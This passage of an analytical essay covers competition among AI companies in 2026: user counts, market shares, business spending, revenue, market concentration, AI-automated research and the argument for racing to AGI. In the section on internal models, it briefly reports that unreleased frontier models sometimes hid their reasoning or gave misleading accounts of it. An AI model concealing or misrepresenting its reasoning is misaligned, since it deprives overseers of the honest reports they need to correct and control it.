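OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Meta had opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to Americans that August, so ChatGPT is closer to what Golder and Tellis call an early leader than to a true pioneer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). It reached a billion in August 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI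 had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

The table compares the companies' own counts with estimates by Sensor Tower, a research firm that measures every app the same way. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google's latest figure, and the others come from The News in Data.

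| Assistant | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 1 billion, October 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | – |
| Claude | Not published | 245 million |

Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May, so the two methods can differ by more than a third. OpenAI's count is stricter than its rivals' because it covers people who use its products every week. But CTV News notes that OpenAI's billion users included people using its other products, such as the programming tool Codex.

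ChatGPT's market share depends even more on what is counted. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's shares of users, Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* reports shares of website visits, and Fortune (2026) reports app shares from the data firm Apptopia. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports shares of sessions, or separate occasions of use, across websites and apps combined.

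| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46% | 28% |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | May 2026 | 53%, down from 76% in June 2025 | 27–28% |
| Apps (Apptopia) | Early 2026 | 45%, down from 69% a year earlier | 25% |
| Sessions (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% |

User numbers understate ChatGPT's lead because someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that people spend about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Multiplying these by Sensor Tower's user numbers gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend with the three, compared with 55% of their users. Rivals have therefore reached many of ChatGPT's users without replacing it as the chatbot they use most.

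### What keeps consumers, and what doesn't

Those figures suggest that habit is a large part of ChatGPT's advantage. Memory may add to it, since ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, and someone who leaves has to explain their job and preferences again. Anthropic has tried to weaken this advantage by letting people import their saved memories into Claude. It isn't publicly known how many people stay with ChatGPT because of its memory.

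Default placement favors OpenAI's rivals. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram and reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. Google has built Gemini into Android phones. These existing products are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and both companies owned them long before ChatGPT existed. But default placement seems better at getting people to try an assistant than at getting them to rely on it, since Gemini's users spend less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT's users spend with ChatGPT.

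Brand loyalty has limits too. Leaving a chatbot evidently takes little effort, though most users need a reason to do it. Americans began deleting ChatGPT in early March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. Huang reports that uninstalls peaked at about 200% above their usual level and that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT has had more downloads every day since, but its lead is much smaller than before.

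Many people use more than one chatbot. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, finds that users of smaller chatbots almost always use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well. A large audience is less secure than it looks, because people who already use two chatbots can gradually move from one to the other.

### How OpenAI lost its lead among businesses

Businesses buy subscriptions for their staff and pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model. The best-known estimates of API spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Pejic cites its 2026 report, and the earlier figures come from its 2025 report.

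| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | Roughly 28–30% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | A distant third |

OpenAI's 2026 share is inferred from Pejic's remark that Anthropic's share was close to double OpenAI's. On these figures, OpenAI had lost its lead by 2025, and Anthropic's gains since then have come mostly from Google and smaller suppliers. Pejic says the figure for Google's share is probably too low, because Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud.

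Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its figures need an independent check. One comes from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses. In April 2026, about 34% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32% paid OpenAI. It was the first month Anthropic was ahead in Ramp's data. The lead is much narrower than in Menlo's figures, but Ramp counts customers, so a company that spends millions on Claude counts the same as one that buys a single subscription.

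The laboratories' revenue also makes Menlo's ratio of almost two to one plausible, despite Menlo's financial interest. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that businesses and consumers each account for about half of OpenAI's revenue, so businesses paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter. If even two-thirds of Anthropic's $17 billion came from businesses, that would be more than $11 billion.

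OpenAI's head start of almost three years in selling model access did not stop Anthropic from catching up. During that time, Anthropic's models were stronger at programming, which many businesses were paying for, though they were not the best overall.

### How readily developers switch

Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one account and switch between them by editing a line of code. Fradkin found that new models gained most of their users within weeks and then levelled off. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while some other new models mostly added to total use. Many apps used several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

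The pattern Fradkin found suggests that developers have reasons to prefer one company's models, and that the company can keep those developers by replacing its own model before a competitor does. If models were interchangeable, each release should have drawn customers from all the others.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that the leading models changed often and that no model was the most popular for every kind of work. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. The study's preliminary estimate of the price elasticity of demand was just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raised use by slightly more than 1% and left revenue about the same.

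OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, published in December 2025, found something closer to a first-mover advantage. Most people who tried a model soon stopped using it. The exceptions were often the earliest users of a model that could do a job its predecessors couldn't. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June were still using it five months later, a higher rate than among later users. OpenRouter argues that these early users had built their work around the model and had little reason to switch. But they might simply have been more committed customers from the start.

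OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching, so they probably switch more than most AI customers. In a 2025 Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders, only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Large companies still want to be able to switch. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that IT departments were avoiding long commitments so that they could change suppliers, and that several Wall Street banks planned to offer their staff more than one model.

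The market was growing so fast that the leader could change quickly even though few customers switched. Suppose businesses spend $100 in total, $50 of it with OpenAI, and total spending then grows to $1,000. If OpenAI keeps every existing customer at the same level of spending but wins none of the new $900, its share falls from 50% to 5%.

### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, from about $6.7 billion in the second. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and more attention to agents. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the same period, which implies that it was already well ahead in the second quarter, with about $11.6 billion.

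When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but can't account for all of it. If half of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept 30%, counting only its own share would reduce its revenue from $17 billion to about $14.5 billion, still 45% more than OpenAI's.

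Reports on OpenAI's growth since then seem to conflict. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue, or run rate, projects a short period's sales over a full year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says OpenAI calculates it by combining subscription income with a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

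OpenAI can report record quarterly revenue even if its monthly sales have stopped growing. Revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year, so an annualized rate of $50 billion at the end of September means that sales rose quickly during the quarter. If sales then stay flat through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

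Outside estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue differ, but they also show growth slowing. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) put it at $55.2 billion on October 2 and $56.25 billion on November 25. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as "headed to about $70 billion", which appears to be a forecast. The Journal's sources said their November figure was about 20% below OpenAI's expectations, which implies the company had expected roughly $62 billion by then. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion.

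The poor reception of GPT-6.2, which the Journal partly blamed for the slowdown, can't explain most of it. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and sales had been almost flat since the beginning of October.

OpenAI's consumer lead also brings in less money than its size suggests. The company has more than 100 million paying users, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. If consumers provide half of its revenue, each paying user brings in up to $17 a month, but the average across all weekly users is about $1.40. OpenAI also has to pay for the computing power that free users consume. It has begun selling advertisements, which could eventually make those users worth much more. For now it operates at a loss, which 凤凰网 puts at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, on an adjusted basis, and Landymore puts at $13.5 billion.

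### Will the market concentrate?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that economies of scale and scope could eventually leave the market to a few companies. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and then pays a smaller amount to answer each request. Its average cost is

F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the amount sold, and c is the cost of serving one more unit. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. A company that sells 2 quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, while a rival that sells a quarter as much has an average cost of $5. Economies of scope strengthen the effect, because the same model can write code, translate and answer questions, and the company can spread its training costs over all of them. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that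 one company gets so far ahead that others cannot recover.

But when Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, they saw fierce competition. Their first draft, from September 2023, had described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. The top OpenAI model was expected to beat Google's best only 55.3% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, that price would be $1, and neither company would recover its training costs. OpenAI still had many more users and much more revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attributed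 to its being first.

Since then the market has become more concentrated, but OpenAI has not kept its lead. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 62% of business API spending in 2023 and about 84% in 2026. Economies of scale may explain why there are fewer large suppliers, but they gave OpenAI no lasting protection. One reason is that developers have to pay for training again every few months to stay competitive, so they can't rely for long on income from a model whose costs they have already recovered. Another is that investors were willing to fund Anthropic while it was small.

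The price war has also been uneven. CTV News reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheap Luna model by 80%, to about the level of Chinese competitors. Parekh finds that OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same list price for their best models. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, which would be hard under true Bertrand competition.

### The "no moat" argument

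In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, later identified as Luke Sernau, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Sernau argued that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that Google should work with open-source developers instead of competing with them. Meta's first Llama model had leaked online that March, and within weeks hobbyists were improving it on ordinary computers. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition that can have less than 1% as many parameters.

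Sernau was right that rivals would copy models quickly, and CTV News reports that many businesses are now turning to cheaper models, including Chinese open-weight ones. But he underestimated how much customers would pay for the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind. For a business that uses AI to write software, a few months' progress may save more in staff time than the better model costs.

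The usual reply to Sernau is that a company doesn't need to protect any one model if it keeps releasing better ones, as Samsung did with memory chips. OpenAI seems to have followed a similar strategy in 2024. Korinek and Vipra note that it repeatedly released an update soon after losing first place on the leaderboard.

Staying ahead on general tests wasn't enough to keep business customers, though. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for most of 2025, but Menlo estimates that Anthropic overtook it among business customers that year.

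## Will AI-run research make leads last longer?

AI-run research could make the leader's models much better than its rivals', but rivals won't necessarily take longer to catch up. Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, mostly because of AI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic gains more from AI than its closest competitors do.

### How a lead could grow by itself

A laboratory whose models do part of its research can use each better model to build the next one sooner. In the earlier equation for the gap between two laboratories, the leader gained a fixed number of points a month from its own research, so copying eventually held the gap steady. Suppose instead that every point of lead adds k points a month to the leader's progress. Then

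dG/dt = (a₀ + kG − b) − δG = (a₀ − b) − (δ − k)G

where G is the gap, a₀ is the leader's monthly progress without a lead, b is the follower's own progress, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower copies each month.

If k is smaller than δ, the gap settles at (a₀ − b)/(δ − k). If k is at least δ and a₀ is greater than b, the gap widens without limit, because each extra point of lead speeds up the leader at least as much as it helps the follower copy. The table uses the numbers from the earlier example (a₀ = 1.2, b = 0.4 and δ = 0.1) and starts with a gap of 8 points.

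| k | Gap after one year | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 0.05 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 0.08 | 15 points | 40 points |
| 0.10 | 18 points | None; grows by 0.8 points a month |
| 0.15 | 28 points | None; grows faster and faster |

Nobody has measured k. Even when k widens the gap a lot, it can lengthen the lag only a little. When k is 0.05, the lasting gap doubles to 16 points, but the leader then gains 2 points a month, so the follower is 8 months behind instead of 6.7.

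### Rivals have research models too

This equation leaves out the help that followers get from their own models. Suppose Birch has the same chips and methods as Alder but started six months later. As Alder's models speed up its research, its lead in points grows. But Birch builds equally good models six months later and gets the same boost, so it stays six months behind. If Birch also copies Alder, the lag shrinks. The lag grows only if Alder gets more out of a research model than Birch gets out of an equally good one, perhaps because Alder has more chips to run it on.

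Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that both copies and speeds up its own research. The paper is about two countries, but the same reasoning applies to laboratories. The follower's progress is

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × 10^(F_B) + δ(F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The scale runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a and doubles every year as the follower adds chips, and by the top of the scale the follower's AI makes research ten times as fast. The second term is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader, and it disappears if the follower catches up.

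Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped advancing. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and that diffusion provides 81% of its initial progress.

Diffusion has to be this important because it fades as the gap closes. At constant speeds, catching a halted leader takes

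T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that needs much longer to catch up than its original lag must have been relying mostly on the leader. The 81% is therefore only as good as the assumed times. In the constant-speed version, a lag of four months would imply 94%, and a lag of eight months 58%.

If both countries go at full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in about the last three. Solving Gan's equations shows that the gap grows from 0.06 to about 0.65 while the lag falls from six months to about five, so the follower is only about a third of the way up the scale when the leader finishes. A lead of a given number of months can therefore matter far more when research is faster.

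Gan's follower is much weaker than a typical frontier laboratory. Its own research equals what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, if the leader stopped advancing.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude at least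 collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

This estimate relies on Claude to judge its own contribution, and it measures the share of work, not speed. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which Claude worked alongside people. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

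METR, which tests AI models, examined the company in October. Its main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's figure is compatible with Anthropic's more cautious statement because it includes acceleration from causes other than AI.

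Later in November METR published tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The models did worse at work that needs judgment than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing a research direction takes similar judgment, laboratories still depend on their best researchers for it.

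None of these findings compares one laboratory with another. The tests of public models provide little evidence of a private advantage, since many rivals can pay to use the same models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things about automated research that at least some rivals don't. But OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November, so OpenAI is probably getting a similar boost from its own models, or making up for a smaller boost with more compute.

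### Models kept for internal use

A laboratory can use its best model for research without selling access to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

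Outsiders can't distill a model without access to it. They see only what its owner chooses to publish, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic produced with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof shows rivals that such a model is possible, but gives them very little to train on.

In the equation for the gap, keeping the best model private lowers δ. If k is 0.05 and secrecy halves δ from 0.1 to 0.05, the gap no longer has a limit. Gan estimates a smaller effect. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower's own research still closes the last part of the gap.

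DeepMind gained no lasting advantage from keeping Gopher private for a year. But Gopher couldn't do research, so it did little to speed up work on the next model.

A company that keeps its model secret also loses sales that could pay for chips. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies would use the model in products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers general access to it. Outsiders might still be able to distill some of the model's abilities from these products.

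The companies may not feel able to use these models freely even for their own research. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Since both companies have such models, secrecy helps them more against followers than against each other.

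### Does holding the record help set the next one?

Access to the best current solution seems to help in other competitions. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets include superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 lap times, programming contests, and 385 AI tasks from the website Papers with Code. In every dataset, records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

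Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many parts. Someone can either start again with new versions of all the parts or improve the best existing solution one part at a time. Each improvement makes the next part worth trying, so records cluster. Over n attempts, the number of records grows roughly as n/ln n, which is faster than if every attempt were an independent guess but slower than if every attempt had the same chance of success.

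The model also predicts an advantage for the record holder when rivals can't see the best solution. Only the record holder can then refine it, while everyone else has to beat it from a weaker starting point. The record holder's chance of setting a new record on the nth attempt should therefore fall only as 1/ln n, and everyone else's as 1/n. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the record holder's chance would fall by half and everyone else's by 99%.

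Yin and Wang tested this on data science contests where participants couldn't see each other's solutions. Current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate over a wide range of attempts, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as 1/n, as the model predicted.

They also studied programming contests whose organizers originally showed everyone's solutions and later hid them for the first two days of each contest. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the solutions. A leader that keeps its work private may therefore stay ahead longer while the field as a whole moves more slowly.

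Yin and Wang suggest that frontier AI works the same way, but they tested the advantage of access only in contests. Record holders may also have been better competitors from the start, a problem Lieberman and Montgomery describe in studies of pioneers. The advantage of access could be larger in AI, though, because an AI model can help develop its successor, unlike a contest entry. So far, no laboratory has stayed in first place for long. Since 2024, another laboratory has matched each leading public model within 19 weeks.

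### Compute and security

Research run by even a very good AI model has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of thinking and programming and five of running experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. If it makes that part instantaneous, the project still takes five, so the speed-up can't be more than twofold. Going faster than that would require more chips or better-chosen experiments.

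Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings support the first step most. For the second step, a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also be discoverable only in larger training runs, which no amount of extra research labor can replace. For the third step, reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier than he expected, so part of the recent acceleration may not come from AIs doing research.

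If experiments become the bottleneck, automated research will mainly favor the laboratory with the most chips, because it can run more copies of its research model and test more of their ideas. That laboratory may not be the first to automate its research, so a wealthy follower such as Google could benefit more than a smaller pioneer.

Theft could end a lead at once. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a scale of five security levels, only the highest of which can stop a top-priority operation by a well-equipped state. They put AI companies at level two or three and expect the higher levels to take much longer than a few months to reach. A thief who copied an internal research model would get the leader's capability and much of its research speed, but would still need enough chips to run many copies. A state that fears falling permanently behind could also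 sabotage or attack the leader's data centers.

### Is a lasting lead a reason to race?

Supporters of racing argue that one country or company will reach extremely powerful AI first and can then use it to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum frame this argument around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. The strongest form of the argument assumes that AGI is achievable soon, that the first to control it could dominate everyone else, that it matters who that is, and that others are already racing or soon will be. Automated research makes the second assumption more plausible, because a small lead could become large before rivals could respond.

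AI companies have made versions of this case to governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Google's advice that US policy should ensure "that America's lead endures", and OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party wants to overtake the United States by 2030. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such systems first. Supporters expect a lead to last because rivals can't afford the data centers, can't buy the best chips under export controls, or can't persuade customers to switch.

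Abiri replies that leads in AI last only months, which is too short to justify giving up safety rules. On a leaderboard where users vote for the better answer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. On the MMLU benchmark, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

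These figures are weaker evidence than they look, and they don't settle whether AI-run research will make leads last longer. MMLU was nearly saturated by then, and the data end before AI did much research. In Gan's model, a lead of five or six months can also cover most of the distance to extremely powerful AI if progress is fast enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better objection, because it considers the possibility of a large lead. They doubt that being one step ahead would be enough to dominate a rival. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and turning better AI into military power also takes factories and weapons. They concede that AI that keeps finding more efficient ways to train its successors could create a big enough lead, unless each improvement is harder to find than the last.

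Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing also depends on what rivals do. They assign each side a payoff of 3 if neither races and, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country that is certain its rival will race therefore does better by racing too, getting 1 rather than 0. They are unsure whether it should race in that case, but they argue that countries can influence each other's choices through agreements and deterrence.

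Companies also race for commercial reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a prize that usually goes to whoever arrives first. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from automated engineering to superhuman science. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. They would also slow to that pace without a rule if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. The hope of a lead therefore causes much of the hurry in the model. But Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 18-month race, so the result isn't evidence that real laboratories behave this way.

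If one laboratory slowed down alone, it would achieve much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would slow down less than it did. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and The Decoder reports that the company wants any such pause to be verifiable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

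A leader that agreed to a pause could not rely on its lead indefinitely, even if everyone kept the agreement at first. In Gan's model of two countries, both sides keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.
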